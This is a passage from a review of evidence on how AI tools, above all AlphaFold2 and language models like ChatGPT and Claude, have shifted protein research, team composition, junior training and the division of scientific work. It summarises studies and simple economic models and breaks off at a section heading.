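Many biologists use protein structures but do not determine any themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of the protein Tmem81, which nobody had linked to reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form the site that the egg protein recognises, and further experiments supported this.

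To find out how common such work had become, Hill and Stein used a database in which expert curators link papers to the proteins they are about. They tracked 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that report structures. Only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before the release. Those proteins had averaged about nine times as many papers as the rest, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes rather than numbers of papers.

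Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2's release, research on proteins with unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise was 35% to 40%. Research on the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Research on what proteins do increased first, and by 2024 the relative increases in research on disease and on interactions between proteins were even larger. Hill and Stein call the shift towards unsolved proteins a "floodlight" effect, the opposite of the streetlight effect.

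The shift is substantial, but research remains concentrated on solved proteins. If we count each paper once and divide it among its proteins, the unsolved 92% of proteins received about 44% of papers before AlphaFold2. The matching estimate, a relative rise of 22%, would increase their share to about 49%.

The rise is also only relative. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the number of recorded papers per year fell after 2021 by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Unsolved proteins therefore kept 71% of their earlier number and solved proteins kept 61%, which is a relative rise of 16% for unsolved proteins. Curators take time to add papers to the records, so much of the fall may be a delay. If they add papers about unfamiliar proteins sooner, the delay could also create some of the apparent shift.

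Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold2 caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved ones did. But only about 2% of all the papers cited them, far too few to account for the whole shift unless most scientists who used a prediction didn't cite it.

Another check compares short unsolved proteins on either side of a length cutoff, because DeepMind published no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research on proteins just long enough to get a prediction rose much more than research on those that were too short. This supports a causal effect, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

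### No shift in early drug research

Drug developers usually begin by testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no sign that these tests had shifted towards unsolved proteins. They estimated a relative rise of 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so they could have missed a moderate shift. Companies also keep many of their tests secret.

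The explanation is probably that a structure isn't enough. Researchers first showed that HIV couldn't produce infectious particles without the enzyme, which gave chemists a reason to block it. For most unsolved proteins, nobody has done that work yet. This is the kind of bottleneck Benjamin Jones's model describes, and the increase in basic research on these proteins may eventually relieve it. A lack of promising proteins is an unlikely explanation, because a programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

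### A long decline in novelty stopped

Hill and Stein's result on neglected proteins concerns papers. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) instead studied which proteins experimenters choose to solve, using 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. They grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited another from the same group more than a year earlier. The one-year allowance covers the time between choosing a protein and depositing its structure.

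The share of structures in an average project that were novel fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold2's release, then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the decline had continued at the same rate. If the decline was already levelling off, however, the share could have followed much the same path without AlphaFold2.

The decline stopped among proteins with confident predictions but not clearly among the others, which suggests that AlphaFold2 was a cause. Papers that cited AlphaFold also studied 38% more novel proteins than papers from the same period that didn't, but this is weaker evidence because a crystallographer who has already chosen an unfamiliar protein is more likely to need a predicted template. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools for proteins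 appeared at about the same time.

Structures from papers citing AlphaFold fitted the experimental data less well on average, but their raw data were also less precise. Among structures with equally precise data, there was no difference in fit. Sun and colleagues conclude that scientists were using AlphaFold2 on harder proteins. The lower average fit is therefore not evidence of a decline in standards.

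Sun and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that use structural information about genes and the proteins they encode, and the shift also appeared in these papers. By 2025, the share of them about genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. The rise was 5.2 points when compared with papers that didn't use structural information. This agrees with Hill and Stein's finding, though the two groups used different collections of papers.

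Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also reports that AlphaFold2 users submitted more structures, including more that were unlike known ones. Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* reports a 45% to 49% rise in users' experimental activity. These scientists chose to use the tool, so selection may explain some of the difference.

Sun and colleagues explain their result with a ratio:

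information gain = chance of success with AI / chance of success without AI

A tool shifts research towards unfamiliar proteins if it raises the chance of solving them by a larger factor than it does for familiar ones. Suppose AlphaFold2 raises the chance of solving a familiar protein from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, and that of solving an unfamiliar one from 10% to 20%, a factor of 2. If success is worth 2 for the familiar protein and 8 for the unfamiliar one, the expected value rises from 1.0 to 1.2 for the familiar protein and from 0.8 to 1.6 for the unfamiliar one, so a biologist would switch to the unfamiliar protein. Templates from experimental structures had the opposite effect, because they helped only with proteins similar to those already solved.

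### Replacing some experiments and helping others

According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's 2026 working paper *AI in the Lab* finds that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those that few other scientists need. Within narrow classes of protein, they moved away from those for which AlphaFold2's average confidence was above 90. Hill and Stein's own study found almost no such change overall. The average confidence score of the proteins whose structures experimenters solved fell by only about one point, while scores typically vary by about ten.

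Mohnen and Gans offer a model in which AlphaFold2 can push experimenters in either direction. At its core is a subtraction:

change in an experiment's value = cost the prediction saves − value of the information it already supplies

The table applies this to three experiments, with invented values in thousands of dollars.

| Experiment | Cost saved | Information already supplied | Change in value |
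|---|---|---|---|
| Show how a drug attaches to a protein with a known structure | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Solve a new protein similar to a known one | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Solve a new protein unlike any known one | 25 | 60 | −35 |

A predicted structure helps with the drug experiment without giving its result, but it already provides much of what a protein's first experimental structure would reveal. A prediction can therefore make an experiment easier and also less valuable, and both effects can be stronger for unfamiliar proteins. Experimenters have no other template for such a protein, so a prediction saves them more work. But the protein's first experimental structure would also have been especially informative, so the prediction removes more of the experiment's value. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

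Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. For each protein, they measured coverage, the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. Coverage averaged 87%. They compared how deposits changed after 2021 for proteins with higher and lower coverage, adjusting for characteristics such as length, family size and earlier research.

| Type of deposit | Full coverage compared with none | Typical protein in the best-covered quarter compared with the worst |
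|---|---|---|
| All | +41% | +14% |
| Follow-ups on proteins solved before 2017 | +64% | +21% |
| New shape of a protein | +41% | +14% |
| Protein with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% | +8% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% | −23% |
| New fold | −62% | −32% |

A fold is the overall arrangement of a protein's chain, and different proteins can have the same fold. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so the last column better reflects the differences that actually occurred.

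Mohnen and Gans estimate that, at full coverage, the yearly chance that an unsolved protein would get its first structure dropped by 31%, from a starting point of about 0.2%. But they also found a drop when they repeated the analysis as though AlphaFold2 had been released in 2016, so part of the decline probably began before the actual release. The first structures that experimenters produced moved closer to known ones. High coverage raised the chance of a first structure for proteins with close solved relatives and lowered it for more distant ones.

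The earlier drift could also explain some of the fall in the last two rows of the table. A family can have only one first structure, so if experimenters were already working through the families that AlphaFold2 later predicted well, fewer of those would have been without a structure by 2022 even if AlphaFold2 had had no effect. The percentages also compare groups of proteins, so they don't mean that the archive received 62% fewer new folds. New folds made up only 1.5% of deposits.

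The evidence for more follow-up work is stronger, because the test with a false release date found no similar problem with it. Laboratories did more follow-ups both on proteins they had already worked on and on proteins that only other laboratories had solved. Follow-ups that remeasured a known structure without adding to it also rose sharply, perhaps because scientists wanted to confirm predictions before relying on them.

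### Where the studies agree and disagree

The four studies measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Outcome | Proteins treated as most affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers that don't report structures | Those without an experimental structure | Relative rise of 16% to 25% |
| Sun and colleagues | Novel share of experimental structures | All, with a separate test for confident predictions | Long decline stopped |
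| Qian | Proteins chosen for experiments | Those with very high confidence | Experimenters moved away |
| Mohnen and Gans | Number of experimental structures | Those with high coverage | More follow-ups, fewer new folds |

The rise in papers that Hill and Stein found is compatible with the lack of new first structures that Mohnen and Gans found. A biologist who can study an unsolved protein using its predicted structure may never need an experimental one. More papers would then be published on the protein without anyone depositing a structure for it, so basic research would spread to a wider range of proteins while experimental structure work would not.

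The steady total in Hill and Stein's data is also consistent with Mohnen and Gans's 41% rise. That figure is for well-covered proteins relative to poorly covered ones, so it could come partly from experimenters moving between the two groups, which would not change the total. Mohnen and Gans's data also run nearly two years longer, and their estimated effect grew over time.

Qian's result is harder to reconcile with the increase in follow-ups on well-covered proteins. Mohnen and Gans point out that Qian's decline concerns X-ray work on proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicted with very high confidence. Their own estimate averages over a wider range of coverage, and the clearest increase was in cryo-EM, at 68%. Crystallographers often had other templates already, so AlphaFold2 may have saved them less work. Nearly perfect predictions could plausibly replace experiments, while merely good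 ones help with them. To test this, researchers could estimate the effect separately for each method and level of confidence.

Sun and colleagues count experimental structures, as do Mohnen and Gans, but the two teams define novelty differently. The next table shows roughly how each definition would classify five new structures.

| New structure | First for that protein | Novel to Sun and colleagues (70% similarity) | First in its family to Mohnen and Gans (50%) | New fold |
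|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another structure of a solved protein | no | no | no | no |
| Unsolved protein, 85% like a solved one | yes | no | no | no |
| Unsolved protein, 60% like a solved one | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unsolved protein, 20% like any solved one, familiar fold | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unsolved protein, 20% like any solved one, unfamiliar fold | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always have the same fold. A shift towards proteins like the one in the third row would therefore raise Sun and colleagues' measure of novelty without adding any families or folds.

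The samples also differ. Mohnen and Gans included only proteins that a curated database had listed before 2017, while Sun and colleagues started from the whole archive. If AlphaFold2 drew experimenters to recently discovered proteins, only Sun and colleagues' sample would show it.

They also use different baselines for the period after the release. Suppose the novel share for well-predicted proteins was 62%, 60% and 58% in the three years before the release and stayed at 58% for the next three, while the share for poorly predicted proteins was always 50%. If the earlier trend had continued, the share for well-predicted proteins would have averaged 54% in the later years, so the actual share was 4 points above the trend. A difference-in-differences comparison of averages would instead show a fall of 2 points, from 60% to 58%. Mohnen and Gans found a decline with the false release date, which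 makes this explanation plausible, but it fails if novelty was falling just as fast among poorly predicted proteins.

A real disagreement may therefore remain. Sun and colleagues find that confident predictions helped to stop the decline in novelty, while Mohnen and Gans find that such predictions reduced the number of structures from new families. Researchers could settle this by applying both definitions of novelty to the same structures and allowing for different trends before 2021 in well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins.

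### Data for training later models

AlphaFold2 was trained on protein structures determined by experiment, and it now influences which experiments scientists do. Mohnen and Gans worry that later systems could therefore be trained on more, but less varied, data. Prediction systems can already wrongly give a protein the shape of a similar one in their training data. Training them on structures with unfamiliar folds would help to correct such errors.

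The extra follow-up experiments are also useful for training. AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. Structures that show a protein in several shapes or with a drug attached are the kind of data such a system needs. Mohnen and Gans therefore don't claim that AlphaFold2 has made the archive worse for training overall, and they didn't test any later model.

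Their concern is that laboratories have little reason to consider the needs of future models when choosing an experiment. In the model, each structure has some value as training data, and the laboratory receives only a fraction θ of it:

missing reward = (1 − θ) × value as training data

For example, a laboratory might have to choose between two experiments with the following values.

| | Follow-up on a known protein | First structure of an unfamiliar protein |
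|---|---|---|
| Value to the laboratory before AlphaFold2 | 8 | 9 |
| Value to the laboratory after AlphaFold2 | 10 | 7 |
| Value as training data | 2 | 6 |
| Total value after AlphaFold2 | 12 | 13 |

If the laboratory receives none of the training value, it switches to the follow-up after AlphaFold2 arrives, even though the unfamiliar protein is still worth more in total. It would choose the unfamiliar protein only if it received more than three quarters of the training value. Nobody has measured the actual values, and with other numbers the follow-up could be the better choice for everyone.

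Mohnen and Gans suggest that public funders and AI developers could pay for structures from unexplored protein families. Couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, doubts that a shortage of structures holds later models back, because their developers have plenty of money. He adds that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, doesn't consider data the problem either. If they are right, a narrower archive would matter less for future AI, though biologists would still lose the discoveries that unfamiliar proteins might have brought.

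### AlphaFold2 as a guide to language models

AlphaFold2 broadened basic research because it supplied specific new information about hundreds of thousands of neglected proteins. A language model has no comparable source of information about subjects that people have written little about. By Sun and colleagues' ratio, such a model would therefore help most with familiar questions and could narrow research. An AI agent that can run specialised models or collect its own data might have a different effect.

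AlphaFold2's predictions come with confidence scores, and experimenters can check the predictions against their own data. A crystallographer who starts from a badly wrong template will usually find that it doesn't fit the data. Ryu argues that AlphaFold2 helped experimenters partly because predicting a structure comes before testing it, which may not be true in other fields. A hypothesis from a language model, by contrast, may take months to test.

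Agrawal and colleagues distinguish strong design aids such as AlphaFold from tools that help scientists come up with questions, which they expect to have subtler effects. Pauli's team already had a question about fertilisation, and AlphaFold2 provided a useful clue. Evidence from structural biology is therefore a better guide to the effects of AI that supplies a missing piece of information than of AI that suggests what to study. The drug result probably applies more widely, because language models also leave bottlenecks in place.

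Economists will find it harder to study the effect of language models in the same way, because ChatGPT became available for every subject at once and there is no list of which subjects gained the most. They could create one by testing a model on questions from many narrow topics when it is released. If language models draw researchers towards topics on which the models give better answers, those topics should gain papers relative to similar topics on which the answers are worse.

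## What staffing and career records show about specialisation

AlphaFold2 changed which proteins biologists study, and AI could also change what kinds of scientist a laboratory needs. Much of the thinking about this starts from Benjamin Jones's 2009 "burden of knowledge" argument that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to master before they can contribute. They can train for longer, learn a smaller part of their field, or team up with people who know the other parts.

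Suppose a student learns 10 methods a year and a typical project requires 50. After five years, she can do the project alone. A generation later, a typical project requires 140 methods. One student could learn them all in 14 years, or two students could each learn a different half in seven. If two students split the methods, training takes seven years instead of five, each scientist knows half of what the project needs, and the project takes two people instead of one.

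AI could reverse this trend or continue it:

people needed = (methods required − methods AI supplies + methods needed to use AI) / methods each person knows

If AI supplies 80 of the project's 140 methods and using it well requires 10 new ones, people need to cover only 70, which one person can do. AI then lets people work more widely in smaller teams. If it supplies only 30 methods and using it requires 40 new ones, people need to cover 150, and the project needs a third person. AI is then another specialism the team has to hire for, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model of scarce AI experts.

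The first outcome seems more likely with language models, which cover many subjects and accept requests in plain English, and the second with specialised models, at least while they are hard to run. But a scientist who uses a language model outside her own field is poorly equipped to notice its mistakes, so she may still need a colleague who can spot them.

### Hiring computer scientists

Cavalli, in *Responding to Advances in AI*, studied academic laboratories that took part in the protein prediction contest, where the first AlphaFold far outperformed earlier programs in 2018. Specialists who ran laboratories responded by expanding them and hiring more computer scientists, while generalists reduced theirs and moved towards a more general mix of skills. Average laboratory size could therefore have changed little even if nearly all the laboratories had reorganised.

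These laboratories were trying to solve the same problem as DeepMind, so their hiring shows more about how scientists respond to a powerful rival than about how they use a new tool. In *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group, lead researchers who had published papers on protein structures both before and after 2020. They compared 692 adopters, defined as those who had published a paper that used AlphaFold, with 2,822 researchers who hadn't.

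Adopting AlphaFold raised the share of computer scientists among a structural biologist's collaborators by 0.48 percentage points. After 2020 there was one such collaborator for every 11 adopters and one for every 40 non-adopters. The estimated increase for all outside disciplines together was almost the same, at 0.49 points, but could have been due to chance. There is therefore no sign that AlphaFold led structural biologists to collaborate more with outside disciplines other than computer science. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reference lists of AI papers.

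The effect also shrank between 2022 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues think this is because simpler versions of the software, better tutorials and a web-based AlphaFold3 let biologists work without specialists. If so, a specialised model creates a need for specialists only until it becomes easy to use.

Even the small effect may not be due to AlphaFold. About 11% of adopters had published at least two computer science papers themselves, compared with 6% of non-adopters. A biologist might also start working with a computer scientist for some other reason, and that collaboration might then lead to an AlphaFold paper.

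### Who benefited from AlphaFold2

Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, avoids part of this selection problem by comparing all structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, before and after AlphaFold2. Structural biologists published as many papers as before, but their new projects received 10% more citations and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. They also moved away from their earlier lines of research. This shift fits Hill and Stein's finding that the number of experimental structures held steady, since biologists can publish the same number of papers on different subjects. It doesn't show that individual biologists broadened their work, because they can switch from one group of proteins to another without covering a wider range.

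The gap in citations between highly cited structural biologists and the rest widened. Highly cited scientists were also twice as likely to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research. Average citations can rise even if some scientists' work is cited less. Suppose a highly cited biologist's new projects go from 40 citations to 46, and a less cited colleague's go from 10 to 9. Their average rises by 10%, but the highly cited biologist now has about five times as many citations as the colleague, up from four times.

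Established scientists may have had more suitable projects, better equipment or colleagues who could run the software, or they may have been more willing to change direction. Wider access to support would probably narrow the gap if any of the first three explanations is right, but make little difference if only the last is.

Language models, by contrast, mostly had larger effects on less experienced researchers. Less established authors responded most to AI feedback in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and early-career social scientists had the larger rise in output in Filimonovic and colleagues' data. This difference makes sense if a language model mainly supplies skills that experienced scientists already have, such as writing fluent English, while AlphaFold2 supplies protein structures, whose value depends on knowing how to use them. But the studies also measure different outcomes. The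 language model findings concern revisions to drafts and numbers of papers, while the AlphaFold2 findings concern citations.

### Larger projects with fewer authors per paper

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined proposals to a large international funding agency. They used keywords and a language model to find proposals involving AI, and linked proposals to their budgets, teams and later publications. Projects with AI had larger teams, spent more of their money on people and covered a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and most of the difference was among the most successful projects.

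Teams could be larger because AI reduces the work needed for each task and encourages scientists to attempt more tasks. But ambitious scientists may be more likely to include AI in a proposal, and they would have asked for more people anyway. The data include rejected proposals, so the result doesn't depend only on which projects the agency chose to fund.

Hao and colleagues found the opposite for published papers, which had fewer authors if they used AI. Both results can be true, because a grant often pays for several papers. For example, a nine-person project that uses AI might publish three papers with four authors each, while a six-person project without AI publishes one paper with six authors.

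The best evidence on language models and team size comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*. They analysed the full texts of 144,930 papers from PLoS and Nature journals, using a detector similar to Kusumegi and colleagues' to estimate how much of each text a language model had altered. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if it scored higher than 95% of the papers published in the same group of journals before ChatGPT. They matched about 13,500 AI-assisted papers with others from the same journal and discipline whose first and last authors had similar records.

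The AI-assisted papers averaged 6.13 authors and the others 6.39, or about one fewer author for every four AI-assisted papers. The difference was almost identical in the two groups of journals, though in the smaller Nature sample it could have been due to chance. Language models may have replaced some co-authors who would have helped with the writing or the code.

The true difference could be larger, because some of the papers counted as AI-assisted probably weren't. By definition, 5% of the earlier papers exceeded the threshold. If 5% of papers written without AI still exceed it, they make up about two fifths of the Nature papers that Zhang and colleagues counted as AI-assisted, and about a sixth of the PLoS ones. Zhang and colleagues also left out single-author papers, so they couldn't detect cases where AI had replaced a scientist's only collaborator. They cite a 2026 study by Matsui that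 found single-author papers had rebounded in several disciplines.

AI-assisted papers also had less experienced authors, but much of this difference is a selection effect. In the PLoS journals, these authors' careers were on average 2.3 years shorter than those of other authors in the same period, and the gap shrank to 0.6 years after matching. Younger scientists seem more likely to write with AI, which would produce a gap even if AI did not make teams younger.

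### Growth followed by decline

In *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026), the same technology first enlarges research teams and then shrinks them. A laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgement, and other members who carry out the work. AI makes the work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a growing share:

members employed = amount of work taken on × share of the work that people still do

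The table uses Fourie's benchmark values for a laboratory that starts with four members besides the leader. Under these values, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and doubling the amount of work raises the laboratory's output by about 52%. The last column is a separate calculation for a laboratory that can't increase its spending.

| Share of the work AI does | Work taken on, compared with no AI | Members in Fourie's model | Members with a fixed budget |
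|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 9 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 24 times | 19 | 2.9 |
| 93% | 93 times | 26 | 1.7 |
| 97% | 174 times | 21 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 316 times | 0 | 0 |

In Fourie's model, the team grows until AI does about 93% of the work. By then the laboratory spends about 15 times as much as it did at the start, which few funders would allow. With a fixed budget, the team shrinks from the start. Whether AI enlarges teams may therefore depend less on how good the AI is than on whether funders pay for more research as research gets cheaper. The larger teams that Hosseinioun and colleagues found were in grant proposals, where scientists can ask for more money.

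Teams never disappear if some tasks always require people, as in fields that depend on physical experiments. With the benchmark values, a field's teams eventually shrink only if less than 7.4% of its work always requires people. Fourie estimated the physical share of work in 30 fields, and only seven fell below that level, including algebra, statistics and theoretical computer science. In the other 23, teams would keep growing towards a stable size.

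Fourie also followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to the end of 2025 to see whether team size had changed differently for those whose earlier work was more physical. Fourie detected no difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one in either direction. Fourie considers this a baseline from before AI agents spread, because social scientists started using coding agents in large numbers only in late December 2025.

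In the model's forecast, teams in algebra and number theory, and in theoretical computer science, stop growing around 2027 or 2028 if scientists in those fields eventually let AI do nearly every task it can. If they eventually let it do somewhere between 80% and 100% of those tasks, team size peaks in only about half of Fourie's simulations. Fourie plans to check the forecast against records up to the end of 2029.

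### Training junior scientists

Junior scientists learn by doing much of the work that AI can now take over, such as debugging code and reading the literature. If they learn less from each year of training, the burden of knowledge grows. A student who learns seven methods a year instead of 10 knows 49 after seven years instead of 70, and a project that requires 140 methods then needs three people instead of two. AI would have to supply at least 42 of those methods for two people to be enough again.

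*A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 Reddit discussions about the use of language models in computing research. Many commenters worried that students who hand over the hard parts of a task complete it without learning the skill. One wrote that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill". The problem can compound, because students need the same skills to check what the model produces.

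Some students said they limited the damage by writing the code that determined whether a result was correct and leaving routine code to the model, or by delegating only tasks they could have done themselves. A few with dyslexia or ADHD said that language models made research accessible to them, so a ban would also have drawbacks.

These are opinions from people who chose to post, and nobody tested their skills. De Freitas and colleagues cite more direct evidence that students who had practised with unrestricted AI access performed worse once they lost it. This supports the commenters' worry, but doctoral students have years to develop their skills and a supervisor who may notice what they can't do.

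A laboratory also has little reason to protect its students' learning. If a student needs 40 hours to find an error and an AI agent needs five, the laboratory saves 35 hours by using the agent. If the student never learns to find such errors, most of the harm falls on her and her future employers. Mohnen and Gans describe a similar problem with protein structures used as training data.

Career records give only hints about whether this is already happening. Yu found that the scientists leading papers on protein structures had more years of experience, on average, after AlphaFold2 than before. This may be because junior scientists had fewer chances to lead such papers, because they moved to other subjects, or because the remaining projects became harder, as Sun and colleagues' results suggest. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders sooner. This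 need not contradict Yu's finding, because it compares adopters with non-adopters, while Yu's describes a whole field. Neither study measured what junior scientists learned.

Economics may offer clearer evidence, because many future doctoral students first work as research assistants in formal pre-doctoral jobs. According to *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), universities including Harvard, MIT and Stanford have formed a consortium around these jobs, and Microsoft and Google present their own as a route into leading doctoral programmes. Researchers could count the posts advertised each year to see whether economists hire fewer assistants now that AI agents can write much of the code. To see whether assistants still learn as much, they could test them without AI at the start and end of the job and compare the gains across employers that allow different amounts of AI use.

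## What usage records and surveys show about the division of work

Staffing records show who joined a project, but not which parts of the work they handed to AI. The companies that run language models can see this more directly because they keep records of what scientists ask the models to do. Three large studies of such records appeared in late 2026. Each was done by a company studying its own product, which gave it an interest in the results.

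In September, Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a study of Gemini. In November, Liao and colleagues published OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covered Claude. Anthropic's team includes Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research tasks described earlier, and Carolyn Stein, who co-wrote the study of neglected proteins.

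| | Google and MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | About 15 million Gemini interactions, filtered for scientific work | Over 580,000 scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 research sessions with Claude |
| Survey | 637 scientists in the US and UK | 251 of the 1,819 scientists | 528 scientists |
| People surveyed | Members of online panels | Members of a free ChatGPT plan for researchers | Mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences |

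None of the surveys used a random sample of scientists. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, warns that frequent AI users may be overrepresented in the online panels. Only 7% of the scientists on those panels said they rarely or never used AI, compared with 42% who did not use it in a 2025 worldwide survey of researchers cited by Aiken (2026). Adoption had been rising quickly, from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, so the way the panels recruited scientists may explain only part of the difference. Respondents to the worldwide survey were also less enthusiastic about AI. Only 27% felt adequately trained in AI tools, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

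### What the records miss

Each company sees only how scientists use its own product. A geologist might search for papers with Gemini, write code with Claude and polish her draft with ChatGPT, and each company would see a different part of her work. Differences between the three studies may therefore come partly from how scientists divide their work among tools. Anthropic's main sample also covers only individual subscriptions, so it leaves out scientists who use Claude through a university's account.

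To protect privacy, all three groups used software to sort the records. 许 reports criticism that nobody could check the sorting of OpenAI's messages by hand, because the researchers never read them. Anthropic tested its software on 5,000 artificial conversations whose correct labels it knew. According to a Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, the software picked the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%. When the test conversations didn't repeat the wording of the label, accuracy on tasks dropped to 64%. Results for broad categories, such as data analysis, are more reliable than those for individual tasks, because many mistakes will be between similar tasks in the same category.

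Outside researchers can't easily repeat these analyses. Anthropic acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data on real AI use, and that the analyses they publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude's records.

### Language models and specialised models

Only Codreanu and colleagues, of the three groups, also covered specialised models. They listed more than 2,600, for uses such as predicting protein structures, discovering materials and forecasting the weather. The scientists they surveyed used specialised models about as often as coding assistants, so chatbot records alone leave out a good deal of AI use.

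Scientists used language models for coding, general analysis and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two are complements, which means that having one makes the other more useful. This is plausible, since a language model can write the code that feeds a protein sequence into AlphaFold and sorts the output. But scientists might use the two for different tasks even if neither made the other more useful, so this division of work doesn't prove that they are complements. Stronger evidence would be that scientists use specialised models more after they gain access to a better language model.

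### Who proposes ideas and who refines them

Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the scientists they studied had used ChatGPT to explore or develop research ideas. They counted anyone who sent at least three such messages, a low threshold given that the average scientist sent about 320 messages in all.

智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) breaks down scientists' messages to ChatGPT about ideas. In about 35%, the scientist supplied a specific question and asked for help with it. In another 36%, the scientist had an idea and wanted ChatGPT to improve it. Only about 23% asked ChatGPT to propose a research question, and the remaining 6% fitted none of these categories. Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those working on a particular question usually brought it themselves.

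This division of work reduces the risk that everyone will end up with the same ideas, since Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models gave varied answers to varied questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by Xu, still worries that using AI for new ideas will concentrate research on the same popular topics.

The number of messages is a poor guide to their influence. One suggestion that a scientist adopts could determine her work for the next two years, and so might matter more than fifty messages about wording. Liao told *Nature* that it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers. Finding out would require linking the usage records to the scientists' later publications.

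Scientists also stayed involved after handing over a task, on average following up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. But the records don't include checks made outside ChatGPT, such as a physicist testing a derivation on paper, so an answer checked that way can look the same as one accepted without being read.

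The records also show that more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, according to 许, a use that many journals restrict. Some of these manuscripts may have been their own drafts or papers they were reading, so the figure doesn't establish how many scientists broke a journal's rules.

### What scientists hand over and what they consider important

Anthropic compared the work scientists give to Claude with how they spend their research time. The time estimates come from SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks built with a language model, and the Claude sessions come from August and September 2026. "Claude" in the table means the general chat and office tools, and Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code. The figures are from 박's summary and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

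| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering, but they use Claude relatively little for either. Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task and accounted for 18.6% of Claude sessions.

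Anthropic suggests several reasons. Gathering data often means physical work, such as taking blood samples, that a language model can't do. Some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves or think AI isn't good at it. Others may discuss ideas during a session that the software labels as data analysis. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version of Claude made for research, ideas and hypotheses accounted for 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time.

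Anthropic's 4.2% is a share of sessions and OpenAI's 68% is a share of people, so both figures can be accurate. A scientist who spends four of her 100 sessions on ideas counts as someone who uses AI for ideas, even though ideas make up only 4% of her use.

AI can contribute a lot to a task that accounts for a small share of sessions. Coming up with ten hypotheses may take one session, while fixing the code for a single analysis may take twenty. The shares also add up to 100%, so when scientists use Claude Code for more data analysis, the share for ideas falls even if they discuss as many ideas with it as before.

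Scientists' use of Claude for different tasks fairly closely followed how well AI could do them, as rated by a language model. The highest-rated fifth of tasks had about twice the share of Claude sessions that it had of research time, and about four times the share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which included most physical tasks.

Use differed between fields for similar reasons. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine each had a smaller share of Claude sessions than of researchers. If AI speeds up research where people use it most, the gap between computational and laboratory fields will probably grow.

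### Planning the work and carrying it out

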